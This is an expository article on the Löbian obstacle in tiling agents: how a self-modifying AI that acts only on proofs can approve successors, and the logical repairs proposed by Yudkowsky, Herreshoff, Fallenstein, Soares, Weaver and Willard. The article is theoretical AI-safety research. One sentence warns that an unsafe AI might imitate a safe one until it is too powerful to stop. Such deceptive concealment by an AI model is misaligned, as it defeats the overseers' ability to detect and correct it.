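A 2013 announcement of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a paper by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, allows for this. It describes the purpose of proof as keeping each rewrite from adding a significant independent risk, and disclaims any hope of absolute safety. For example, suppose the original axioms have a 1% chance of containing a disastrous error. If each of a million rewrites adds an independent one-in-a-million risk, the total risk is about 64%. If proofs remove the added risks, the total stays at 1% however many rewrites there are, but the proofs don't reduce that 1%.

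Yudkowsky modeled such proofs on chip design. In a 2008 book chapter, he pointed out that formal proof is a good idea for a chip with 155 million transistors, because engineers can't patch it after it ships. People guide the search for a proof and a computer checks every step, so a proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. A human checking the longer proof would run a high risk of missing an error. He acknowledged that the theorem provers of the time could not design and verify a whole chip by themselves, because the number of possibilities to search grew exponentially.

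Engineers can write down what a chip's circuit should do. It is less clear what to prove about an AI, since nobody can prove that its actions in the world will turn out well. Yudkowsky and colleagues proposed proving something about its aims. Someone inspecting the chess computer Deep Blue could show that it searches for winning positions, but not that it will beat Garry Kasparov. An AI can learn from a failed tactic and try another, so its tactics don't need the same certainty as its aims.

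This is a good argument for making rewrites extremely reliable if there will be many of them and mistakes are permanent, but neither condition is certain. The million rewrites were an illustration, and an AI that made only ten would accumulate far less risk at the same error rate. People might also catch a bad rewrite and restore an earlier version, as the archive in the Darwin Gödel Machine allows. Yudkowsky and colleagues cautioned against relying on this because an unsafe AI might imitate a safe one until it was too powerful to stop.

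### The mailing-list exchange of 2004

Before he made this argument, Yudkowsky had described a reason why an AI might be unable to find the proofs it needed. He posted it in October 2004 on SL4, a mailing list about the future of AI, under the subject line "A difficulty with AI reflectivity". He thought a Gödel machine would have to prove a new proof checker sound before adopting it, which Löb's theorem rules out when both use the same axioms.

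Adding an axiom that the original axioms are consistent only postpones the problem. The machine could then approve a new version without the extra axiom, but Yudkowsky wrote that this version could not approve any further rewrites.

Ames (2004), in *Re: A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, objected that people make decisions despite reasonable doubt, and that a designed system could do the same with as little doubt as its designers liked. It could also check its conclusions against the world. This is a sensible objection to requiring proof for everything. But if a system is to rewrite itself a million times, the doubt about each rewrite has to be tiny, and Ames didn't explain how a program would measure doubt about its own reasoning.

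Two others thought Yudkowsky was asking for too much. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested that the machine need only prove that if the new checker accepts a statement, either the statement is true or the old checker would have accepted it. Wei Dai, another member of the list, said that the purpose of a new prover was speed, so the machine could simply prove that the old and new provers would prove exactly the same theorems.

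Proofs like these avoid Löb's theorem because they compare two checkers without mentioning truth. Yudkowsky (2004) replied that they don't show that the change is an improvement. He imagined a machine that keeps pressing a button that gives it the equivalent of an electric shock. Pressing it twice as fast would be worse. To show that a faster prover is better, a machine needs to assume that its present prover works, which brings back the difficulty with Gödel's and Löb's theorems.

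Yudkowsky then sketched a repair with two separate tests. A new proof checker would have to accept only proofs that the old one would accept. Any other change would have to increase expected utility, assuming the checker was reliable. This meant some parts of the machine, including the connection between the checker and the rest, would have to stay fixed, so the machine could no longer rewrite everything by one standard. Yudkowsky warned that the sketch might contain a catastrophic flaw. Even if it worked, it would not have satisfied him, because he wanted an AI that could weigh up different systems of mathematics, and a machine that accepted only its old checker's proofs could not do that.

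Dai answered that a careful choice of axioms would achieve the same result without separate tests. He conceded that such a machine would miss many improvements and could not correct errors in its axioms, such as a carelessly defined utility function. Yudkowsky called this "the entire problem of Friendly AI in a nutshell". So in 2004 he saw Löb's theorem as one difficulty within the larger problem of giving an AI the right aims. He also doubted that anyone knew which axioms would work, since he had never seen a formal system for proving facts about the expected utility of a theorem prover.

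Fidika (2004) based a different objection on random strings. A string of n bits is random if no program shorter than n bits prints it. Suppose an AI is asked for the first random string of n bits, where n is larger than the combined length of the AI's code and the task description. If the AI printed the right string, its code and the task description would together form a program shorter than n bits that prints it, so the string would not be random. Rewriting itself would not help the AI, because its original code determines every rewrite. Fidika concluded that a self-improving AI must draw on its environment, which would slow it down. The argument does establish a limit on what a closed program can compute, but Yudkowsky's difficulty arises even when a program's goal is only to build a successor as capable as itself.

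### From the cartoon guide to the workshops

For several years the problem received little attention. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff introduced *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* (2008) with a single bracketed sentence about AI, which says that being unable to trust a proof system identical in form to one's own "may be an issue for self-modifying AIs". The 2010 paper with the million code changes doesn't mention Löb's theorem, but it lists the Gödel machine as a toy model that researchers could extend.

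Yudkowsky gave the problem much more prominence in a 2011 talk at the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference. The talk was called "Open Problems in Friendly Artificial Intelligence", according to comments on *official videos from the singularity summit*. The open problems he listed included how an agent with limited time should handle uncertainty about mathematics, and how to work out a person's utility function from a realistic model of how they make decisions. But the talk was largely about self-modification, according to *AI reflection problem*, a post on his community's website. The challenge was to build an AI that could prove things about its own proofs and modify itself on that basis, without losing some of its ability to do so again.

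Yudkowsky told an interviewer around this time that he expected 95% of the difficulty to lie in finding out which theorem was true and worth proving. Participants in the discussion under the post disagreed about what a solution would have to show, which suggests that he was right to worry about this. One revived Dai's proposal. Another replied that an agent that acts on the assumption that it is consistent might copy its theorem prover but could not justify copying the rule that lets it act on that assumption, because knowing that an action is good if the agent is consistent does not prove that the action is good.

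A third suggestion was to give up full self-modification. A fixed outer program would search for proofs and replace an inner program whenever it found a better one. The inner program could rewrite itself freely, while the outer one would be an inviolate level in Hofstadter's sense. But the inner program acts in the same world as the outer one and might alter or destroy it, so the outer program would still have to reason about changes to itself. One participant complained that anyone who wanted to understand a problem Yudkowsky considered critical had to read seven-year-old mailing-list posts.

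The institute then began to organise research on it. In *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky said the plan was to bring together people who could map the theoretical problems involved in building friendly AI, and to find the money to pay them. The institute did this mainly through research workshops. At one in November 2012, Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano helped refine Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's work on self-modification, and a second workshop followed in April 2013.

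Between the two workshops, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (March 2013) briefly stated the difficulty: in the most obvious design, each new version of an AI has to use a weaker proof system than the version that built it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set out the problem in full in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a draft paper of about 20,000 words on agents that approve successors of the same design.

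## The Löbian obstacle to trusting a successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called their agents "tiling" because the design repeats without limit, like floor tiles, with the same goal in every copy. Their 2013 paper treats self-modification as a special case in which an agent builds a successor to replace itself. The most straightforward tiling design fails because of Löb's theorem.

### An agent that acts only on proof

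The agent has a goal G, a set of possible actions, and a formal system T that contains PA and some facts about the agent's surroundings. It performs an action only after proving in T that the action achieves G, and otherwise does nothing.

A successor built this way might never find a proof, so its parent can't guarantee that building it will achieve G. The rule must therefore also allow actions that change nothing important. Good(b) means that if the agent performs action b, then either G comes about or nothing important changes. The agent performs b only if it has proved Good(b).

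Suppose that one of the agent's possible actions is to build a successor with the same goal, rule and system T. The parent would like to reason as follows, where b stands for any action the successor could take.

1. If the successor performs b, then T proves Good(b).
2. If T proves Good(b), then Good(b) is true.
3. So if the successor performs b, then Good(b) is true.
4. So whatever the successor does, either G comes about or nothing important changes, and building it is good.

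The parent can prove line 1 by inspecting the successor's design. For example, it might verify that no current reaches the successor's motors until a checker has accepted a proof of Good(b). Lines 3 and 4 follow by ordinary logic. The argument fails at line 2, because the parent would have to prove in T that □Good(b) → Good(b) for every b, which is part of the soundness schema for T.

Suppose T proves line 2 for every b. If T also proved that all the successor's actions were good, it would prove Good(b) for each one, and by line 2 each would be good. T can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if T proves that every action is good, then every action is good". By Löb's theorem, T then proves that every action is good. So the parent can prove line 2 only if it can also prove that every action the successor could take is good. But then the successor wouldn't need proofs and could pick its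 actions at random.

This is the Löbian obstacle. In the MIRI interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), Fallenstein, a researcher at Bristol University who had attended two of the workshops, explained why it seems so strange. The agent can't take the step at line 2, but its designers would take it without hesitation because they trust proofs in T. If they didn't, they would have given the agent a different system.

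The obstacle remains even if the parent understands its successor completely. Rice's theorem sets a limit on understanding programs, and *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) connects it with the impossibility of a universal method for certifying improvements. But such a method would have to judge every possible program, while the parent has to judge only one, which it designed itself.

### Two registers

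In the paper's example, two registers must end up holding numbers whose sum is 8 and whose product is 12, which only 2 and 6 satisfy. Suppose the successor can write any two digits into the registers, but does so only after proving in T that they meet both conditions.

If the parent knows that the successor will write 2 and 6, it can check that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12, and approve the successor without considering its proofs. But if the parent knows only that the successor will write some pair it has proved correct, the parent can't approve it. The parent would have to rule out 3 and 5, for example, which have the right sum but a product of 15. That requires a proof in T that T does not prove 3 × 5 = 12, which is impossible if T is consistent.

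In this case the designer can easily avoid the obstacle by having the successor add and multiply the digits, since T can prove that a routine for doing this gives the right answers. The obstacle matters for goals that no such calculation can check. For example, an agent that wants a machine to keep running safely for an unlimited time can't watch the whole future before acting, so it has to rely on an argument.

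### The Vingean principle

A parent that could predict every action of its successor would not face the obstacle. It could prove Good(b) for each action b that the successor would perform, as with 2 and 6, and would never need line 2. But it would then have done all the successor's thinking in advance, so there would be little point in building the successor.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore required that a parent be able to approve a successor without knowing exactly what it will do. They called this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to predict agents smarter than themselves.

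Deep Blue is the usual illustration. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play just as well by making the same moves. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but according to *Vingean reflection*, knowing how it searched gave them good reason to believe that it was trying to win. As a chess program improves, its programmers can become more confident that it will win while finding its next move harder to predict.

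In the formal model, the principle restricts what the parent may use. The parent may prove statements that begin "for every action b", but it may not rely on knowing which b the successor will choose. The four-line argument above follows this restriction, which is why it needs line 2.

One reader of the Arbital page objected that a person with enough time could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper and predict every move. That is true, so the principle has to be limited to what a parent can work out with the time and information it has. Even a parent fast enough to run the successor's whole program in advance would not know what the successor would observe, such as Kasparov's replies.

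Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, compare a military drone with an artificial general. Existing verification methods could show that a "smart" drone obeys certain rules of engagement. But an artificial general running an entire war has to come up with unexpected strategies, so its builder can't list them and check each one.

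The Vingean principle also explains why these researchers worked with proofs, although they did not expect real agents to base all their behaviour on them. The usual model of a rational agent maximises expected utility, and according to MIRI's *New report* (2015) that model fails to reflect the principle. To calculate the expected utility of building a successor, a parent would normally start from what the successor would do in each situation. With proofs, it can instead reason about all the successor's actions at once.

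### A finite line of successors

A parent with stronger axioms than its successor can prove line 2. If the parent reasons in T+1, it has the soundness schema for T as an axiom, so it can approve a successor that reasons in T.

Suppose the first agent reasons in T+3. It can approve a successor that reasons in T+2, which can approve one that reasons in T+1, which can approve one that reasons in T. This last agent can still act on its own proofs, but it lacks the soundness schema for T, so it can't approve another agent that reasons in T. The first agent can therefore have at most three generations of successors.

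If T is PA, the last agent could continue for a while with even weaker successors that use fragments of PA, because PA proves the soundness schema for any finite set of its own axioms.

The limit remains even if a designer starts at an infinite level of the ladder. An agent that reasons in T+ω has the soundness schemas for T, T+1, T+2 and so on, but not for T+ω, so it has to choose a successor at some finite level. If it chooses one at T+1,000,000, the line has at most a million more generations after that successor.

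Starting at T+ω+1 only delays the choice of a finite level, since that agent can approve a successor in T+ω, which then has to choose. A line of agents that starts at T+ω·2 can pick a finite number twice, once when it drops below T+ω·2 and again when it drops below T+ω. However high the first agent starts, the line has to end, because each successor must have a lower ordinal than its parent and, as with the Goodstein sequences, ordinals cannot descend forever.

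A program meant to improve itself would also lose some ability to prove things with each rewrite. This may be a worse problem than running out of generations, since a designer could choose a very large number at the start. For example, a device might accept any number, run the Goodstein sequence from that number until it reaches 0, and then press a button. An agent that wants the button pressed and reasons in PA+1 can approve the device for every possible input, because PA+1 proves Goodstein's theorem. Its successor can't, because it reasons in PA, which doesn't prove the theorem.

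*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the obstacle too broadly as "forbidding full certification of a structural successor", since an agent in T+1 can certify that everything a successor proves in T is true. The obstacle blocks the obvious argument for trusting a successor as strong as the agent itself. It does not rule out every other argument, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff themselves found some technical ways around it.

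### Agents that compare expected utilities

The agent described so far either achieves its goal or does nothing, but the obstacle does not depend on this. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, derived it again for an agent that compares expected utilities.

Their agent has a fallback action for each thing it might observe, which could always be to do nothing. Another part of the program, the suggester, may propose a different action, together with a proof in T that its expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. If the agent verifies the proof, it takes the suggested action. Otherwise it takes the fallback. Nobody has to trust the suggester, because a bad suggestion would fail the check. Anyone who believes the theorems of T can see that the agent does at least as well as its fallback.

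If the parent applies this reasoning to a successor of the same design, it can prove that the successor will take either its fallback action or an action that T proves to be at least as good. To conclude that the action is at least as good, the parent again needs the soundness schema. By Löb's theorem, T would then have to prove that every possible action, whatever the successor observes, is at least as good as the fallback. If the fallback is to do nothing, T would have to prove that no action could make things worse, which a designer would not want an agent to believe.

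Fallenstein and Soares treat the Gödel machine as an agent of this type whose fallback is to remain a Gödel machine. It has difficulty approving a successor that uses the same axioms. It also has a second problem, because Schmidhuber's target theorem requires a rewrite to be strictly better than carrying on. If the machine's axioms were inconsistent, it could prove anything, so by carrying on it might happen to "prove" that it should adopt the best possible policy, and then adopt it. The machine can't rule this out because it can't prove its axioms consistent. They conclude that it can't prove that any action is strictly better than the fallback.

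This conclusion is too strong for very simple worlds. In the example with one lever, the machine could prove that switching immediately was best, since even the luckiest inconsistent machine could not have done better. The argument is stronger when the machine can't prove that a rewrite comes close to the best possible result.

### Four wishes for a better design

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted four things from an agent's reasoning:

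- The agent can tile without limit, so that no generation has to be weaker than the one before.
- Its beliefs about "all" are coherent. If it believes that it can prove φ(n) for every number n, it also believes that φ(n) is true for every n.
- It trusts its own code. If it knows that its program would prove φ, it can rely on φ without running the program first.
- It trusts an exact copy of its reasoning somewhere else as much as it trusts itself.

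The wish about outside copies matters because a self-improving agent is part of the world it acts on. It might move to new hardware or spread its work across many computers. An agent that trusted only the reasoning on its current computer would have a reason to stay there, even if the other computers were just as reliable.

The mathematician Nik Weaver restated three of these wishes as puzzles about a machine M that may perform some action once it has verified a sentence A. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver 2013), M builds an assistant that reasons in the same system S and reports when it has found a proof of A. M knows that the assistant reasons correctly, but when the report arrives, M can conclude in S only that A is provable. Before acting, M has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it already knows how the check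 will turn out.

M can have the same difficulty with its own code. It might have a short proof that a certain procedure would produce a proof of A, even though the proof of A would be astronomically long. M then knows it could prove A with enough time, but it can't act on that knowledge.

Weaver points out that a designer could handle both cases by changing M's instructions so that a proof of □A allows any action that a proof of A would allow. M would still be unable to prove A from □A, but it would no longer need to do so before acting.

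The wish about "all" is harder to satisfy. Suppose the action requires a proof that A(n) is true for every n, but M has proved only that □A(n) holds for every n. A machine that reasons in PA is in this position with Goodstein's theorem. Letting M accept a proof of □φ in place of a proof of φ does not help, because M has not proved that the general statement is provable, and it may be unprovable in S.

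Weaver shows that if a consistent system S contains PA and has axioms that a machine can recognise, S cannot always infer "A(n) is true for every n" from "□A(n) holds for every n", where □A(n) means that S proves A(n). Let A(n) be "n is not the number of a proof of ⊥ in S". Reasoning in S, take any n. If n is not the number of such a proof, a finite check in S confirms this, so S proves A(n). If n is the number of such a proof, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). So S proves that □A(n) holds for every n. If S could then infer that A(n) is true for every n, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

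So no such system can fulfill this wish, at least as Weaver states it. A designer has to settle for something weaker, such as a machine that is allowed to act on "□A(n) for every n" without believing "A(n) for every n".

### What the model was for

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not predict that the obstacle would stop anyone from building AI. The announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes the paper's content as very far from how a realistic AI would work, and first-order logic as a poor way to represent most of the world outside a computer chip. In the interview, Fallenstein likewise called the agent a toy model and expected any practical AI to reason with probabilities.

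Yudkowsky defended the simplification by comparing it to chess. Describing a program that would play perfect chess with infinite computing power is much easier than building Deep Blue. But a person who could not describe that program would be confused about chess and would have no hope of building Deep Blue. Similarly, he thought, someone who could not solve the paper's simple problems must be very far from building a stable self-modifying AI. He added that he could not be certain the two cases were alike.

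Soares and Fallenstein support the comparison with some history. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a famous chess-playing automaton could not be a pure machine, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the position. Claude Shannon supplied the idea Poe lacked in 1950, when he described an ideal player that searches the tree of possible moves and replies.

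Shannon's ideal chess player, which searches the whole tree of moves, was useful to later programmers because Deep Blue searched part of the same tree. The tiling agent would be similarly useful only if realistic AI systems also relied on something like proof when they approved changes to themselves.

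## Repairs that change the logic

An agent that starts on the ladder PA+1, PA+2 and so on eventually runs out of successors, but there might be an endless series of other systems in which each trusts the next. Here, one system trusts another if it proves the uniform version of the other's soundness schema.

### An endless series that fails

The simplest attempt is a series T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, in which each system is PA plus the soundness schema for the next one. For every formula φ,

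Tₙ has the axiom: for every x, if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ(x), then φ(x).

The first agent reasons in T₀, its successor in T₁, and so on. No system has an axiom about its own soundness. According to Stiennon's workshop note *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, the definition picks out exactly one series of systems, even though it looks circular because each system depends on the next, without end.

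The series is inconsistent. All the systems have the same form, so raising every index in a T₀ proof by one turns it into a T₁ proof. The T₀ axiom "if T₁ proves φ, then φ" becomes "if T₂ proves φ, then φ", which is an axiom of T₁. The formula ⊥ contains no index, so a T₀ proof of ⊥ becomes a T₁ proof of ⊥. This leads to a contradiction in three steps.

1. T₀ proves that if T₀ proves ⊥, then T₁ proves ⊥, because T₀ can describe the copying.
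2. T₀ has the axiom that if T₁ proves ⊥, then ⊥.
3. So T₀ proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent.

The copying is a little delicate, since an index can also be hidden inside a Gödel number, but a different argument avoids the copying. Let C be the sentence "some system in the series is consistent". The argument works inside PA + C, which assumes that some system Tₘ is consistent. Tₘ proves that Tₘ₊₁ is consistent, so it proves C. It also contains PA, so it proves everything that PA + C proves, and PA + C must therefore be consistent. PA + C has now proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent. PA therefore proves that C is false, which means that every system in the series is inconsistent.

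This argument requires of the series only that PA can prove, for all n at once, that Tₙ proves the consistency of Tₙ₊₁. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, credit Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay with the general theorem that no series of consistent systems that a program can list has this property. The theorem also states that some computable series consist entirely of sound systems, each of which proves the next one consistent. PA can prove that any particular system in such a series proves the consistency of the next, but it cannot prove this for all of them at once.

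### Herreshoff's guard

Marcello Herreshoff's repair, in his 2013 paper with Yudkowsky, makes use of this gap. Let ψ(n) be the statement that n does not encode a proof of ⊥ in ZF, the usual axioms of set theory. Herreshoff put ψ(n) in front of each axiom as a guard:

Tₙ has the axiom: if ψ(n), then for every x, if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ(x), then φ(x).

If ZF is consistent, every ψ(n) is true, and PA can confirm each one by checking the number n, so each system still trusts the next. But "ψ(n) for every n" means that ZF is consistent, which PA cannot prove. PA therefore can't prove that every system in the series trusts the next, and both of the arguments above fail.

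To see that T₀ is consistent, work in ZF and suppose that ZF is inconsistent.

1. Let n be the smallest number that encodes a proof of ⊥ in ZF. Then ψ(n) is false, and PA can check that it is false. The extra axioms of Tₙ add nothing, so Tₙ proves exactly what PA proves.
2. Tₙ₋₁ trusts Tₙ, so it is equivalent to PA+1. Tₙ₋₂ is equivalent to PA+2, and so on back to T₀, which is equivalent to PA+n.
3. ZF proves that all the systems PA+n are consistent. So T₀ is consistent.

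ZF therefore proves that if ZF is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent, or equivalently, that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZF is consistent. Suppose T₀ were inconsistent. Then ZF could verify the contradiction and so prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent. So if ZF is consistent, T₀ is too. The later systems are also consistent, because if T₁ were inconsistent, T₀ would prove both that T₁ is inconsistent and that it is consistent. Łełyk and Walsh give essentially this argument for a similar series by the logician Albert Visser.

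The drawback of this repair is that T₀ proves ZF inconsistent. If we add to T₀ the statement that ZF is consistent, the guard provably holds for every n, and the contradiction from the unguarded series returns. T₀ therefore refutes the added statement.

A cleverer guard would not remove this kind of fault. A system is 2-consistent if it proves no false sentence of the form "there is an x such that for every y...", where a finite calculation can check each pair of x and y. Łełyk and Walsh cite a theorem by Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh that no program can list a series of 2-consistent systems in which each proves the next one 2-consistent. Every sound system is 2-consistent, and a system that fully trusts another also proves it 2-consistent. So if a program can list a series in which each system fully trusts the next, every system in it proves something false. If one were sound, the next would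 have to be sound too, and so would all the later ones, which the theorem rules out.

### A sound series with less trust

At a workshop in December 2013, Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein found a series of theories that avoids false theorems by requiring each theory to prove only that the next is consistent. In *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, Fallenstein defines each Tₙ as PA plus the single axiom "if ψ(n), then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent". The proof that the systems are consistent is nearly the same as before. Since they are consistent, the added axioms are all true, so the systems are also sound.

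A proof that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent is enough to justify relying on its proofs of one important kind of statement. Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proves that every number has some property that a finite calculation can check. If a number lacked the property, Tₙ₊₁ could prove that too and would be inconsistent. Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so it can infer that the statement is true. A goal such as "never destroy the world" has this form, provided that a finite calculation can settle whether the world has been destroyed by a given time. These agents can therefore build successors without limit when their goals have this form.

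Fallenstein and Soares extended this to agents that add up utility over time. Suppose each step's utility lies between 0 and 1 and the steps have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. To compare an action with the fallback, the agent has to compare two infinite sums. But after three steps the remaining weights add up to only 1/8, so the total can rise by at most 1/8. The agent can therefore prove that, for every pair of times, the action's utility up to the first time, plus the total weight of all later steps, is at least the fallback's utility up to the second time. Checking any one pair takes only a finite calculation, so the statement has the form the agent can trust.

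The agents get weaker, since each system proves everything its successor proves and also that the successor is consistent. But every system contains PA, so the loss is limited. Logicians measure a system's strength with an ordinal, which for PA is ε₀. These ordinals never rise along the series and cannot fall forever, so Fallenstein concludes that from some generation onwards they stay the same.

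### An unspecified number of steps

In another of Fallenstein's designs, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff included in their paper, every generation uses exactly the same system. The language of PA gains a constant κ, which stands for some number that the axioms do not specify. Call the system Tκ. For every formula φ,

Tκ has the axiom that, for every x, if κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ(x), then φ(x) holds with κ − 1 in place of κ.

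For example, suppose Tκ proves that a machine will run safely for κ steps. If κ is above 0, the axiom lets an agent conclude that the machine will run safely for κ − 1 steps.

These axioms are about the system's own proofs, and a system that simply asserts its own soundness is inconsistent. We can show that Tκ is safe by checking that its axioms are true whatever number κ stands for.

In the base case, κ = 0, so the condition κ > 0 is false and the new axioms hold automatically. The axioms of PA are also true.

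For the induction step, suppose that the axioms are true when κ is n. Then every theorem of Tκ is also true when κ is n. Now let κ be n + 1. If Tκ proves φ, then φ is true with n in place of κ. Since n is now κ − 1, this is what the new axiom requires.

Tκ is therefore consistent, and any theorem of Tκ that does not mention κ is true. In particular, Tκ does not prove that ZF is inconsistent.

Suppose three agents act at times 1, 2 and 3. At time t, an agent performs an action only if Tκ proves that nothing will go wrong before time t + κ. Agent 1 is considering building Agent 2 and has already shown that the construction itself is harmless. If κ is 0, Agent 1 has nothing more to prove. If κ is above 0, it can argue as follows.

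1. Whatever Agent 2 does at time 2, Tκ proves that nothing will go wrong before time 2 + κ.
2. By the axiom, this holds with κ − 1 in place of κ, so nothing will go wrong before time 2 + (κ − 1).
3. That is time 1 + κ, which is what Agent 1's own rule requires.

Agent 2 can approve Agent 3 in the same way, because Agent 3's proofs cover the time before 3 + κ and Agent 2 needs to cover only the time before 2 + κ. An agent loses one step of the guarantee by relying on its successor's proof, but the successor also acts one step later, so the guarantee never shrinks.

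The designers can conclude more than the agents can. They know that the theorems hold for every value of κ, so an action that passes the test is safe for any number of steps. An agent cannot even prove that κ > 0, because this is false when κ is 0, and adding it as an axiom would invalidate the base case. As far as the agent can prove, its rule might allow anything. It can prove only that its own system is consistent if κ > 0.

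κ also has no clear meaning for the agent, since it doesn't measure anything in the world. The rule works because of how the proof is built, and nobody has given the agent a reason to care about κ steps. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* lists a later variant that uses transfinite values, but using them would not by itself give the agent a reason.

### The button that nobody presses

Too much trust in a successor can be as harmful as too little. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is that someone presses a certain button, no matter when. At each step the agent can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step with the same program.

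Let P be the statement that someone presses the button at some time. Suppose that at each step the agent presses the button unless it can prove P on the assumption that it does not press it at that step. In Herreshoff's series, the agent at time 0 reasons in T₀, the agent at time 1 in T₁, and so on. The agent at time 0 considers not pressing the button.

1. At time 1, the next agent will either press the button or leave it alone.
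2. If it presses the button, P is true.
3. If it leaves the button alone, it has a proof in T₁ that P is true all the same. T₀ trusts T₁, so P is true.
4. Either way P is true, so there is no need to press the button now.

The agent at time 1 reasons about the agent at time 2 in the same way, and so on. No agent ever presses the button, even though every agent has proved that some agent will. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

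T₀ can prove this false statement and remain consistent because it also proves that ZF is inconsistent. It follows in T₀ that some number n encodes a contradiction in ZF, and that the agent at time n will have no grounds for trusting its successor and so will press the button. If ZF is consistent, no such n exists and the button is never pressed. A false theorem about set theory therefore directly causes the agent to fail at a practical goal.

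An agent that reasons in ordinary set theory does press the button. It can't complete line 3 for a successor with the same axioms, so it has no proof that waiting is safe. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way set theory solves the procrastination paradox. A repair has to remove the obstacle without allowing the argument for waiting, and they mention that a system based on probabilities has also failed to do this.

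Fallenstein's two designs avoid the procrastination paradox, in which each agent leaves a button for its successor to press and the button never gets pressed. In the sound series, T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent, but this doesn't show that T₁'s theorems of the form "at some time..." are true, so an agent using T₀ can't rely on its successor's proof that the button will be pressed at some time. In the κ design, an agent at time t would have to prove that the button gets pressed by time t + κ. When κ is 0, the button must be pressed now, so the agent can't leave it to a successor.

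But the κ agent also rejects sensible delays, such as a timer that will certainly press the button tomorrow. A designer can avoid this by setting a deadline, as in the goal "Time 100 never passes with the button unpressed." Both designs can handle goals about what must never happen. The agents can then wait, but the last one before the deadline can't find a proof that allows it to do nothing.

### Acting without believing

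Allowing an agent to act on a proof of □φ as it would on a proof of φ does not cover cases like Goodstein's theorem, so Weaver adds a new predicate, "assertible", to the language. Informally, a sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, whether or not that justification is a proof in some fixed system.

The axioms allow an agent to go from φ to "φ is assertible", but not back. If "φ implies θ" and φ are both assertible, so is θ. If φ(n) is assertible for every n, then "φ(n) for every n" is assertible. A further axiom states that the other axioms are assertible. The system can then go through any of its own proofs and show that each line is assertible. It therefore proves that all its theorems are assertible, and that its own consistency is assertible too.

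This does not conflict with Gödel's second theorem, because the system cannot derive its own consistency from the statement that its consistency is assertible. Weaver also has to give up part of classical logic, the assumption that every sentence either is or is not assertible. With that assumption, a version of the liar paradox, "this sentence is not assertible", would make ⊥ assertible.

The agent's instructions then gain a rule that whenever φ licenses an action, "φ is assertible" licenses it too. The agent can then act on an assistant's report of a proof, or on knowing that it could find one, without seeing the proof. PA proves that every case of Goodstein's theorem is provable in PA, so under this rule the agent can act on the theorem by inferring that it is assertible, even without proving it.

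Weaver shows that if the original axioms are true, the system never proves a false arithmetical sentence or proves that one is assertible. Consistency alone is not enough. If the axioms are PA plus the false statement that PA is inconsistent, the system proves that ⊥ is assertible, and the new rule then permits every action.

For action, this satisfies three of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's four wishes: coherence about "all", trust in one's own code and trust in outside copies. Tiling is harder, because a parent has to approve everything its successor might do. One option is to let the successor think but not act. For successors that do act, Weaver introduces constants with κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on. No ordinary numbers satisfy all these equations, since they would have to descend forever, but any one proof uses only finitely many of the equations, so there is no contradiction.

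Agent 1 may act if it proves that its goal is assertible κ₁ levels deep, meaning it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on, κ₁ times. Agent 2 may act if it proves this for κ₂ levels. If Agent 2 proves its condition, that condition is itself assertible, which adds one level and gives Agent 1 the κ₁ levels it needs.

This version seems to fail the button test. If Agent 2 presses the button, the goal is achieved and is therefore assertible at any depth. If Agent 2 doesn't press it, Agent 2 has proved that the goal is assertible κ₂ levels deep, so Agent 1 can prove that the goal is assertible κ₁ levels deep. Agent 1 may therefore do nothing, and so may every agent after it. Weaver's guarantee against false sentences covers any fixed depth, such as five levels or a thousand, but the system proves that κ₁ is greater than every such depth.

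### Giving up part of arithmetic

The computer scientist Dan Willard spent years working out how much arithmetic a system has to give up before it can prove its own consistency. *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles* (Willard, 2001) describes several systems that can do this. They replace addition and multiplication with subtraction, division and other operations whose results are never larger than the numbers they start from.

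One system still proves that any two numbers have a sum, but not that they have a product. It proves its own consistency for proofs that cannot use intermediate lemmas. Another system proves its own consistency for ordinary proofs, but it does not prove that any two numbers have a sum, or even that every number has a next one, although it has a name for each particular number. Both systems can prove, in rewritten form, every PA theorem that says all numbers have some property that a finite calculation can check.

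The limit on large numbers matters because Gödel's argument turns proofs into longer proofs, whose Gödel numbers are far larger. A system that can't prove that such large numbers exist can't carry out the argument.

The system for ordinary proofs contains axioms about its own reliability. For every sentence φ, they state that if a proof of φ mentions no number above i, and i has a next number, then φ holds in the finite world containing only the numbers from 0 to i. Willard gives a short proof that these axioms are safe, provided that the base system's theorems of the relevant kind are true.

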